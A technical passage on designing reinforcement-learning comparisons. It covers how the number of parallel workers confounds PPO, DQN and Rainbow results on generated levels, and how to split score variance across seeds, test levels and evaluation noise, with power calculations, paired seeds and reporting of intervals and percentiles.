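One-step methods update each prediction from a single reward and the next prediction. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best one. One-step Q-learning's speed-up of 24.1 with 16 workers implies that it needed roughly a third less data than with one worker. Mnih and colleagues suspected that multiple workers reduce the bias of one-step methods. Limiting such a method to one worker therefore increases the data it needs as well as the training time, while A3C's speed-up doesn't indicate a similar saving in data.

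The paper's comparison with DQN is less useful for isolating the effect of workers. For each parallel method, the learning curves average the best five of 50 runs, each with a different learning rate, while the DQN curves average all five runs at fixed settings. The paper also includes an early test on changing levels in Labyrinth, a 3D game with a new random maze every episode. An A3C agent with memory averaged about 50 points, with apples worth 1 point and portals worth 10. A3C was the only algorithm tested there, so the result shows that it could learn in changing mazes but not how much its workers contributed.

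A replay memory replaces some of what parallel workers provide. A memory of one million steps holds about 3,900 episodes of 256 steps, so a random batch of 32 transitions almost always comes from 31 or 32 different levels, even if a single worker collected everything. By this measure, DQN with one worker has more variety in each update than PPO with eight. Replay also lets the agent reuse its data. If DQN draws 32 transitions after every step, it uses each stored transition about 32 times on average before discarding it, whereas PPO goes over each Procgen batch three times.

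A replay memory contains only what the agent has already tried. If a single worker never entered the left-hand corridors, the memory has no data from them. A single-worker DQN may therefore lose little variety of levels but still explore less widely than an agent whose workers behave differently from one another. Much of the memory also comes from older versions of the policy, so it is unsuitable for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

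### The same batch from 8 or 128 workers

Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, compared the two larger setups in the first table. They trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million steps with five training seeds, using either 8 workers for 128 steps each, the default in their code, or 128 workers for 8 steps each. Both setups collected 1,024 steps per batch, but the one with 128 workers scored higher across the ten games.

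Coverage was measured by projecting the agent's data onto a two-dimensional map that keeps similar points close together, laying a grid over it and counting the share of cells that contained data. The data from 128 workers filled more of the grid. Since the batch size was the same, this links the higher scores to a wider spread of states, although the rollouts were also shorter. The Atari games don't generate levels, so the extra coverage must have come from different moments and courses of play in the same game. The experiment therefore can't show how much an agent would gain from seeing 132 levels at once instead of 12.

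Mayor and colleagues also found fewer extreme gradient values and smaller network weights with more workers, and they associate both with stable training. They measured the extreme values using the kurtosis of the gradients, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. In these measurements, however, the batch seems to have grown with the number of workers. Larger batches reduce noise wherever the data come from, so the result is little evidence of what adding workers does by itself.

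In BigFish and StarPilot, two Procgen games with generated levels, PPO improved with a larger batch, and it improved more when the additional data came from extra workers than when it came from longer rollouts. This suggests that adding workers is a better way to collect more data than lengthening rollouts, but the test covered only two of Procgen's 16 games.

Other recent results are mostly similar. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), adding workers generally raised scores, even though the total number of environment steps was fixed and the larger batches left fewer updates. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), rewards tended to rise with batch size whether the data came from longer rollouts or more workers, but short rollouts from many workers gave higher rewards and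 shorter training times.

Mayor and colleagues warn that too many workers may produce conflicting learning signals. On generated levels, this could happen when one maze rewards turning left at a junction and another that looks much the same rewards turning right. They don't say how many workers is too many.

The benefit of extra workers also depends on the algorithm. The researchers repeated the study with PQN, a recent form of Q-learning that uses parallel workers instead of a replay memory and drops the slowly updated copy of the network often used to stabilise DQN. Extra workers improved PQN only slightly. The researchers suspect that PPO benefits more because the two algorithms are trained to minimise different losses. A comparison between PPO and PQN could therefore favour PPO more at 128 workers than at 8, even if both algorithms are treated identically.

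### When noise looks like a ceiling

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating noise. The researchers trained PPO to control simulated robots with 512 generated bodies, each counting as a level here. In some runs, the success rate plateaued well below what other runs achieved. An observer might have blamed poor exploration or a network that could no longer learn.

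Their explanation is that the policy was changing too much based on unreliable information. Each batch gives only an estimate of the direction of improvement. If the policy takes a large step after every batch, it jumps around a good solution without settling on it. The stalled agents did keep making large changes to their policies while their scores stayed flat.

The experimenters tested this by loading a stalled agent and strengthening the penalty for moving away from its recent policies. Learning resumed at once, and the agent eventually matched those trained with the stronger penalty throughout. When they weakened the penalty for a good agent, its score dropped to the lower plateau. They had not added workers or an exploration bonus, so the stalled agent's network and data collection method must have been adequate.

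Adding parallel workers makes each batch larger, which makes the gradient estimate more reliable. PPO's clipping also limits how far the policy moves per batch, so with larger batches the policy moves less for each million steps of experience. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and the size of each minibatch (the portion of the batch used for one gradient step) unchanged as workers are added, and taking more gradient steps per batch. With these settings and over a million workers, PPO kept improving for a trillion steps of experience in Kinetix, a varied collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, while standard setups stopped improving before ten billion.

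This suggests that conflicting signals are less of a problem, at least when the batch grows with the number of workers. It also shows that a flat learning curve can be misleading. Standard PPO in Kinetix had stalled by ten billion steps, a very large training budget, but the same learning rule improved much further with more data per update.

### Rainbow on Procgen

These effects are hard to separate after the fact in Cobbe and colleagues' comparison of PPO and Rainbow. They trained both algorithms for 200 million steps on the full range of hard levels, using the same type of image network. Their first attempt with Rainbow, which used default settings, failed even though it already collected data in parallel from 64 copies of the game into one replay memory.

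To reduce noise, they averaged gradients over eight learning processes with shared weights, which made it work. To save time, they then made the batch 16 times larger, updated 16 times less often and raised the learning rate fourfold, which did no harm.

Cobbe and colleagues call the eight processes "workers", but each one ran 64 copies of the game. In the sense used here, where a worker is a single copy, Rainbow went from 64 workers to 512. Their settings imply the following figures:

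| Setup | Copies of the game | Samples averaged per gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, first attempt | 64 | 32 |
| Rainbow, eight processes | 512 | 256 |
| Rainbow, final version | 512 | 4,096 |
| PPO | 256 | 8,192 |

The successful change therefore multiplied both the copies of the game and the samples per gradient step by eight. Averaging eight times as many independent samples cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 2.8 (√8), which fits the explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave. But the agent also drew on eight times as many games in progress. A run with 64 copies and batches of 256 would have isolated the effect of lower noise, and one with 512 copies and batches of 32 would have isolated the effect of more games. Lower noise seems more likely to explain the recovery, since random draws from the memory already mixed many levels, but this was not measured.

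In the final comparison, PPO was much more consistent across the 16 games, while Rainbow was significantly better in several. Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why Rainbow remained unstable and scored poorly in other games. The algorithms also differed in ways unrelated to workers, including their discount factors. Rainbow's was 0.99 and PPO's was 0.999, so a reward 200 steps away was weighted by 0.13 in Rainbow and 0.82 in PPO. Rainbow's low scores could come from its lower discount factor, the remaining noise, or a real weakness on changing levels.

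If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, 200 million steps of training would have suggested that Rainbow can't learn Procgen. They had already used parallel workers, but that didn't rule out a problem with noise.

### Workers that explore differently

Changing the number of workers can unintentionally change the exploration policy. DQN's random moves become less frequent over its first million frames. If a program advances this schedule only once each time all the workers take a step, the schedule lasts a million steps with one worker and 64 million with 64. An agent with 64 workers and a budget of 25 million steps would never reach the end of the schedule, so adding workers to help DQN could make it perform worse.

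Giving each worker its own ε can make a rare sequence of actions more likely, even if the average ε stays the same. Suppose an agent in a maze has four possible moves at each step and can reach the cheese only by making three moves in a row that it currently rates as bad. Random actions choose each move with equal probability, so a worker makes a particular bad move with probability ε/4. If ten workers all use ε = 0.1, the chance of the full sequence from a given starting point is 0.025³, or about 16 in a million. If nine workers use ε = 0.05 and the tenth uses 0.55, the average is still 0.1, but the chance for a randomly chosen worker rises to about 260 in a million, roughly 17 times as high.

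PPO explores through the randomness of its own policy, which the entropy bonus helps to preserve. Its workers normally share one policy, and they behave differently because they are in different states and sample different actions. Adding workers to PPO therefore changes exploration less than giving each DQN worker its own ε. Experimenters can also change exploration without changing the number of workers, as with RIDE's bonus in MiniGrid.

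*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) widens the range of states from which training starts. At the beginning of each episode, a separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum. The main agent then takes over from the state that policy reached and trains only on its own part of the episode.

The first experiment used a small cross-shaped grid with four training levels, each with its own start position and background colour. On the shortest path to the goal, the agent could choose the right move from the colour alone. Ordinary PPO solved all four levels but didn't reliably solve levels with a new colour. When each episode began with up to eight random moves, the agent saw every colour in many positions, so colour no longer predicted the right move. This agent learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but did significantly better with the new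 colours.

The results on Procgen were much weaker. Weltevrede and colleagues used 200 training levels, five training seeds and an exploration phase of up to 200 steps, guided by the RND bonus. Test scores did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. They were possibly better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and possibly worse in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games with possible gains, other objects move on their own, so the situation changes even if the player does very little.

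This is some evidence that a wider range of start states adds little in most Procgen games, although the experimenters suspect that their exploration policy wasn't very good. The exploration phase also used up environment steps from which the main agent learned nothing. Mayor and colleagues found that more workers helped in two games, BigFish and StarPilot. That finding may not carry over to games like Maze, where nothing moves unless the player does.

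### Matching the workers

The basic control is to keep the total number of environment steps and the batch size fixed and vary only the number of workers. Adding two runs with a larger batch shows whether the amount of data per update matters more than its source. For PPO with 25 million steps and 256-step episodes, the four runs would look like this:

| Workers × steps | Batch size | Batches in training | Levels per batch |
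|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 24,414 | 12 |
| 128 × 8 | 1,024 | 24,414 | 132 |
| 8 × 2,048 | 16,384 | 1,526 | 72 |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 1,526 | 192 |

If 128 workers collecting 8 steps each (128 × 8) outperform 8 workers collecting 128 steps each (8 × 128), the way of collecting data matters even at the same batch size. If 8 × 2,048 does just as well, a larger batch from the same eight workers is enough, and less noise is the more likely explanation. Both comparisons are imperfect because, at a fixed batch size, adding workers means shortening the rollouts. One remedy is to cut the 128-step rollouts into eight-step pieces when computing advantages, so that both versions rely on the critic equally often.

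A further run can separate the effect of level variety from the effect of the number of workers. With a fixed training set of 200 levels, the experimenter could put 16 workers on each level at a time, so that 128 workers cover only about eight levels at once. If the 128 workers no longer have an advantage over eight workers, the advantage came from mixing levels; otherwise, it came from something else the extra workers provide, such as a wider range of states within each level.

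When the baseline is a single-worker DQN, the control is the same DQN with parallel collection and the rest of its training unchanged. The memory should hold the same number of steps, ε should fall according to the total steps taken by all workers, and the number of updates should stay the same. A DQN that updates after every step makes 25 million updates in 25 million steps. If 64 workers each take a step before every update, it makes only about 390,000, and the reduced training could hide any benefit from the workers. A separate run can then give each worker its own ε to test exploration.

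Even when two algorithms use the same number of workers, their ranking may depend on that number. *ReLU to the Rescue* (Jesson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSOP, a modified form of A3C, and tested it on simulated robots without generated levels. VSOP beat PPO with one worker and 2,048-step rollouts, but did worse than PPO with 2,048 workers and ten-step rollouts. The second setup also used a batch ten times larger and a different simulator, so the number of workers may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

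Jesson and colleagues then fixed the batch at 2,048 steps and varied the number of workers, retuning VSOP's settings for each setup. With spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, VSOP did best with few workers and got worse as they increased. Without it, the trend was less clear but seemed to be the reverse. A setting chosen for one worker can therefore hurt performance at 128, which is a reason to test both algorithms with few and with many workers and to tune them equally in each case.

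In the earlier maze example, the new method solved 60% of held-out levels with 64 workers, and the baseline solved 40% with one worker. Suppose the baseline reaches 52% with 64 workers. Data collection then accounts for 12 points of the 20-point gap, and the 8 points that remain when both methods use 64 workers must come from noise, the training budget and the algorithm. If the new method falls to 41% with one worker, the two methods perform almost equally in that setting, and the new method's advantage comes mainly from making better use of parallel data.

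## Separating variance from seeds, levels and test episodes

Suppose two agents would each solve half of all the mazes a generator can build, and an experimenter tests each agent once on its own set of 20 random mazes. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) for each agent, or about 11 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times larger, about 16 points. A gap of 20 points or more will therefore appear in roughly 27% of such comparisons, even though the agents are equally good. With 20 mazes per agent, scores of 60% and 40% would be weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

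Testing on more mazes shrinks this error. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, does the same calculation for language model tests. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions and 55.6% on a test of 500.

Even a large test measures only the two agents being tested. Running either algorithm again with a new training seed would produce a different agent, which might be better or worse. Results vary between training runs, between levels and between repeated attempts at the same level. Each kind of variation adds noise to a comparison and needs a different remedy.

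### Four kinds of variation

A simple model splits the result of one test episode into five parts:

y = μ + seed + level + seed×level + noise.

Here y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and μ is the average over all runs and levels. The other terms are deviations from that average:

- **Seed:** some runs learn better than others and score higher across all levels.
- **Level:** some levels are harder than others for every run.
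- **Seed×level:** a run does better or worse on a particular level than its own ability and the level's difficulty would suggest. For example, a run that learned to favour left turns may do unusually well in a maze where the cheese is on the left.
- **Noise:** the same saved weights succeed on a level in one attempt and fail in the next, because the agent picks its actions at random from its policy. This is evaluation noise.

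Statisticians call this a crossed model because every run is evaluated on every test level. It comes from generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much of the variation in test scores is due to pupils, questions or markers.

A single test of each run can't separate the last two terms. If a run fails on one level, it may be bad at that level or it may have been unlucky. The experimenter therefore saves a checkpoint of each run and tests it several times on the same levels, with new random numbers for the actions each time. With S runs, M levels and R repeats, the four variances follow in order:

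1. The spread between repeats of the same run on the same level gives the noise variance, σ²_noise.
2. Averaging the repeats leaves one number for each pair of run and level. After the experimenter subtracts each run's average and each level's average, the remaining spread is σ²_seed×level + σ²_noise/R. Step 1 supplies the second part.
3. The spread between the runs' averages is σ²_seed + σ²_seed×level/M + σ²_noise/(MR), which gives σ²_seed.
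4. The spread between the levels' averages gives σ²_level in the same way, with S in place of M.

These variances then predict how precise any other design would be. For n_s training seeds, n_m test levels and n_r repeats, the variance of the mean score is

Var(ȳ) = σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×level/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_level/n_m.

The last term matters only for claims about levels outside the test set. If the claim is only about the tested levels, their difficulty is part of what the experimenter wants to measure. More seeds reduce the first three terms but not the last, and more repeats reduce only the noise term.

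### Sixty runs on one small task

Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used this model in *Memory or a Clock?* to separate the sources of variance in a comparison in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast version of MiniGrid-style grid worlds. Each level is a 7×7 grid containing a red ball and a green key. The agent sees only the 5×5 patch in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the ball. A random policy succeeds on about 14% of the test levels.

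The study used A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, to train two networks: an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and an MLP, which is about a quarter of the size and responds only to the current view. Reveron-Fonseca trained each network on the same 30 training seeds for 200,000 environment steps, using a single worker and the same 64 training levels. Each trained network then played 64 held-out levels once, and its saved weights were evaluated three more times. Retraining with the same seed reproduced the weights exactly, so repeating a seed would have added no information.

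The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap this large, although later experiments in the same study traced most of it to something other than memory.

The individual runs' scores were less certain. Across seeds, two re-evaluations of the same MLP weights had a correlation of only 0.70. The variances for the MLP show why:

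| Source | Variance per episode | Standard deviation, in points | Share of a run's variance on 64 fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 5.7 | 58% |
| Level | 0.0911 | 30 | none |
| Seed×level | 0.0184 | 14 | 5% |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 36 | 37% |

Noise dominates a single episode but averages out over a test. For one run played once on 64 levels, the variance is

0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0055.

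The noise term contributes 0.0021 of this variance, or 37%. The seed term is now the largest, because testing on more levels can't change how well the agent learned during the run.

The level term is the largest source of uncertainty in claims about new levels. With 64 test levels, it alone gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 × √(0.0911/64), or ±7.4 points, so adding training seeds cannot narrow the interval for the MLP's score on new levels to ±5 points. With 30 seeds, the formula gives about 177 levels as the number needed to reach ±5 points.

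The same variances show what other designs would achieve for the MLP:

| Seeds × levels × repeats | 95% interval for the levels tested | 95% interval for new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 64 × 1 | ±4.6 points | ±8.7 points |
| 100 × 64 × 1 | ±1.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| 10 × 64 × 4 | ±3.9 points | ±8.4 points |
| 10 × 256 × 1 | ±3.8 points | ±5.3 points |

The last two designs both use 256 test episodes. For claims about new levels, playing 256 different levels once each is far better than playing 64 levels four times each. Repeats are still useful in a pilot because they are the only way to measure the noise between episodes on the same level.

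These numbers apply to one small task, one learning algorithm and two small networks, so another environment would need its own pilot. Even for this task, 30 seeds only narrow the MLP's seed variance to between 0.0012 and 0.0053. All runs shared training levels, so the seed term doesn't include variation from the choice of training set.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on the size of the gap an experimenter wants to detect. The usual standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap and detects a true gap of size δ 80% of the time. If V is the variance of the gap from one seed to the next, the required number of seeds is about

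n = 7.85 V/δ²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and follows from those two percentages. Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds. In the XLand-MiniGrid study, V was about 0.0134, so a 10-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.0134/0.01 = 10.5, or 11 seeds.

Reveron-Fonseca made this calculation for three ways of scoring a run, each with one evaluation per checkpoint on a fixed set of levels:

| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
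|---|---|---|---|
| Final success on test levels | 3 seeds | 11 seeds | 43 seeds |
| Average success during training | 2 seeds | 3 seeds | 9 seeds |
| "Task acquired", yes or no | 24 seeds | 93 seeds | 369 seeds |

The figure of three seeds is optimistic because the formula assumes the variance is known. An experimenter who estimates it from three differences needs a wider interval, with a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96.

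The LSTM led by 25 points in final success but by only 5.8 points in average success during training, because both networks scored low early on. By the same formula, two seeds would be enough to detect the 25-point lead, while the 5.8-point lead would take six or seven, even though average success during training seems to need the least compute to measure.

The yes-or-no verdict on whether a run "acquired" the task takes by far the most compute to measure reliably. A run acquired the task if its success rate on 32 validation levels reached a threshold, usually 75%, at two consecutive checkpoints. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs and none of the MLP runs acquired the task. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same LSTM checkpoints with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the verdict's variance.

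Judging runs by whether they pass a threshold magnifies small measurement errors. Based on the noise variance in the LSTM's final test, a score on 32 levels has a standard error of about 5 points. A run whose true success rate is exactly at the 75% threshold will therefore score above it about half the time, and each result counts as a full pass or fail. With this measure, evaluating each checkpoint three times reduces the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. For a 5-point gap in final success, the number falls only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation in final success comes from real differences between runs.

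Researchers had known for years that results from a handful of seeds could mislead. Henderson and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016. If the test is valid, a result that extreme should occur in about one in 600 random splits. Either the split was very unlucky or the test's assumptions don't hold for such data.

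Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that averaged fewer than five runs or published only the best ones, as the A3C paper had done. They suggested choosing the number of runs by power analysis, the type of calculation used above. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) then worked this out for deep reinforcement learning. These analyses treat a run's score as a single number. The crossed model also shows whether extra compute would be better used on seeds, levels or repeated tests.

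### Sharing seeds and levels between algorithms

An experimenter can sometimes get a more precise comparison without any extra runs. In a paired comparison, algorithms A and B get the same seeds and levels, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. With n pairs, the variance of the mean difference is

Var(D̄) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two algorithms' scores across seeds, and ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. If both standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and one of 0.9 cuts it by 90%. With no correlation, the formula is the same as for independent runs, and a negative correlation makes pairing worse.

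Sharing test levels is the most dependable form of pairing. Suppose the two agents from the opening example play the same 20 mazes. If their successes are unrelated, they get different results in half the mazes, and the standard error of the gap is still 16 points. If they differ in only 10% of mazes, because both solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones, the standard error drops to √(0.1/20), or 7 points.

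The XLand-MiniGrid results show the same benefit. The published seed counts imply that the gap between the two networks had a level variance of about 0.037. If each network had been tested on a separate set of levels, that variance would have been at least 0.091, which is the MLP's contribution alone. The levels that were hard for one network weren't exactly those that were hard for the other, but testing both on the same levels still removed more than half of the variance.

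Sharing training seeds can help just as much when the two systems are nearly identical. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared two versions of a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. Only one version let the government pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions' outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

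Under one of the government's objectives, the payment lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Pairing the runs gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating them as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the economy towards one of a few tax regimes, and that the payment rarely changes which one.

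Two different algorithms may have much less in common. In XLand-MiniGrid, pairing by training seed barely reduced the variance of the gap between the LSTM and the MLP. The standard deviations across seeds were 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. If the runs were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12.0 points. The published interval implies almost the same figure, so the correlation between paired runs must have been close to zero.

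The correlation between two agents' results can disappear for several reasons, even when their runs share a seed. Networks of different sizes need different numbers of random values for their initial weights, so if one generator supplies all the randomness, every later draw differs between the runs. Separate generators for the weights, the levels and the actions prevent this, but the agents' paths can still diverge. After their first different action, the random number that makes one agent turn left at a fork may be drawn while the other is in a corridor, where it can't turn. A faster agent also finishes more episodes, so after a million steps it has seen levels that the slower one hasn't reached.

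The same divergence happens during tests. Reveron-Fonseca gave both networks the same random numbers for choosing actions on each test level. The noise variances were 0.0778 for the LSTM and 0.1313 for the MLP, which add up to 0.2091. The noise variance of the gap between the two networks was 0.2111, so sharing the random numbers did not reduce the noise in the gap.

When the correlation is zero, a paired analysis with five seeds typically gives an interval about 20% wider than an unpaired one, because it has fewer numbers from which to estimate the variance. Sharma argues that pairing has no drawback in this case, which is true of the variance formula but not of the estimated interval. The difference is small with 20 or more seeds, and sharing test levels will often make up for it.

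Pairing also allows a simple test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the algorithms were equally good, each seed's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The experimenter randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the real one. None of Reveron-Fonseca's 200,000 random flips reached the 25-point gap. Three pairs have only eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

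### Test levels are not extra training runs

An experimenter with three runs might test each on 1,000 levels and report a result based on 3,000 episodes. With the MLP's variances, treating those episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The crossed model gives 3.5 points, and even testing on a million levels would hardly reduce this error, because results vary between training seeds and the experimenter used only three.

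*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one animal. Watching one rat run a thousand mazes teaches you a lot about that rat, but it doesn't show how much rats differ. A claim about the algorithm therefore needs several independently trained agents, and the sample size is the number of training seeds.

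Not every run needs to use the same test levels. Fixed levels are convenient, but anything unusual about them affects every run. An experimenter can instead draw 64 new test levels for each training seed and give the same 64 to both algorithms. Levels are then nested within seeds, so each level belongs to only one seed. The level variance is divided by the total number of levels in the experiment, and its term becomes σ²_level/(n_s n_m).

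For the MLP with ten seeds, this change alone narrows the interval for new levels from ±8.7 points to ±5.2, with the same number of test episodes. It helps even more when estimating the gap between the two networks. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that estimating this gap to within ±5 points for new levels would take 178 seeds with a fixed set of 64 levels. Assuming the same variances, about 22 seeds would be enough if each pair of runs had its own 64 levels, because the experiment would then cover 1,408 levels. However, using different levels makes it harder to tell whether a particular run scored well because it learned well or because its levels were easy.

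Training levels raise a similar problem. Many Procgen experiments train every run on levels 0 to 199. Repeating the training with more seeds shows how much results vary between runs on those 200 levels, but not how much they would change with another 200. Measuring that requires generating several training sets. Each seed then usually belongs to only one set, so seeds are nested within sets.

Suppose the choice of training set and the choice of seed each move the score by a standard deviation of 6 points. An experimenter can afford 20 runs:

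| Design | Variance of the mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 training sets, 1 seed each | 36/20 + 36/20 = 3.6 | 1.9 points |
| 4 training sets, 5 seeds each | 36/4 + 36/20 = 10.8 | 3.3 points |

Treating the second design's 20 runs as independent would typically give a standard error of 1.8 points, little more than half the true figure. The simplest correction is to average the five runs within each set and analyse the four averages. Using a new training set for every run gives a more precise estimate, but it can't separate the effect of the set from that of the seed. That is fine if the claim is only about training on a random set of 200 levels.

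An experimenter comparing two algorithms should train both on the same training sets and take the difference in their scores within each set. A set that is easy to learn from then affects the difference less, provided it helps both algorithms about equally. If it helps one more than the other, the difference still varies from set to set, and only more training sets can reduce the effect of that variation on the average.

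### What an interval leaves out

Current practice in reporting results owes much to a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they examined comparisons on Atari 100k, a benchmark with a small training budget, where researchers often used five runs per game. If researchers compared only the averages, a change that did nothing appeared to help about half the time, as expected, because two equally good algorithms rarely tie and either is equally likely to come out ahead. Several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

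"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so one very lucky or unlucky run has less influence. It paired this score with a bootstrap interval. The experimenter draws a new sample of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. When an experiment covers several games, the experimenter resamples each game's runs separately.

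When bootstrapping results on generated levels, the experimenter should resample whole runs, or pairs of runs, rather than single episodes. Resampling single episodes is the same mistake as counting 3,000 episodes as 3,000 runs. Likewise, the interquartile mean should drop runs rather than levels. The objective is the average over all the levels the generator produces, so dropping the hardest and easiest levels would change the task.

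If an algorithm fails in one run out of five, the interquartile mean can hide all of those failures, even though they are part of the algorithm's behaviour. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about discarding outliers, since researchers rarely have an independent reason to exclude a poor run. In the XLand-MiniGrid study, the choice made little difference. The gap was 24.3 points with the interquartile mean and 25.1 with the ordinary mean.

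No method of calculating an interval can recover what a small sample missed. With three runs, a bootstrap can draw only ten distinct samples, none of which can contain a score outside the range already seen. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination, and calculated intervals from different numbers of seeds. On average, the 95% interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped so much that the order of the algorithms was unclear.

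On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar results and the next 17 varied more. This can easily happen when an algorithm fails only occasionally. If it fails in 20% of runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and their narrow interval won't reflect the failures.

An interval for the mean shows how well the experimenter knows the average, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. The result someone can expect from training the algorithm once depends on the spread between runs, which more runs don't reduce. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. The scores were compatible with a bell-shaped distribution in only about 32% of cases. Many distributions were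 lopsided or had two separate groups of scores.

In one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores around zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't reach down to them. A simplified example shows how this happens. If 70 of 100 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the results are:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 560 |
| 95% interval for the mean | about 490 to 630 |
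| Mean ± one standard deviation | about 190 to 930 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

No run scored within the interval for the mean, and the failures are visible only in the percentiles. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores.

They also compared DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games with 100 runs each. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile (49% of the score range) was above DQN's 95th percentile (28%). With a gap that large, a few runs would have been enough to show which algorithm was better. Despite its higher average, Rainbow was only slightly more consistent from run to run, with 14 percentage points between its 5th and 95th percentiles, compared with 17 for DQN.

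Percentiles need many runs. With only five, the 5th and 95th percentiles are little more than the worst and best results, but an experimenter can still plot every run. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, for a small grid world where an agent treats a patient. Medicine relieves the symptoms for a while, but visiting certain gene sites in the right order makes the symptoms decline permanently. All algorithms used the same 50 training seeds and 50 test episodes.

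Ordinary Q-learning, which had no record of the sites it had visited, averaged 32.0 points, against 83.7 for a version that tracked its progress. The 32.0 average combined very different results, with individual runs forming a dense cluster of low scores and a wide scatter of higher ones. At the end of training, only half of the 50 runs triggered the lasting recovery in most of their test episodes.

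## Evaluation choices that change the score

More runs and more test levels make a score more precise, but the score still depends on the test procedure. The same trained weights can score far above chance under one procedure and below chance under another.

Keshari measured several of these effects on eight Procgen games, training PPO on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps with 16 workers. Each game had six runs, with three seeds for each of two image networks. Each trained agent played 384 episodes on 100 held-out levels under each of two rules for choosing actions. The random floor is the score on the same test of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

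| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.79 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 2.08 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.97 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 2.26 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 2.43 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 2.57 |

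These agents are weak by Procgen standards, with an average normalised score of 0.19 on held-out levels. They trained for about a third of the standard budget for the easy setting.

### Sampled or most probable actions

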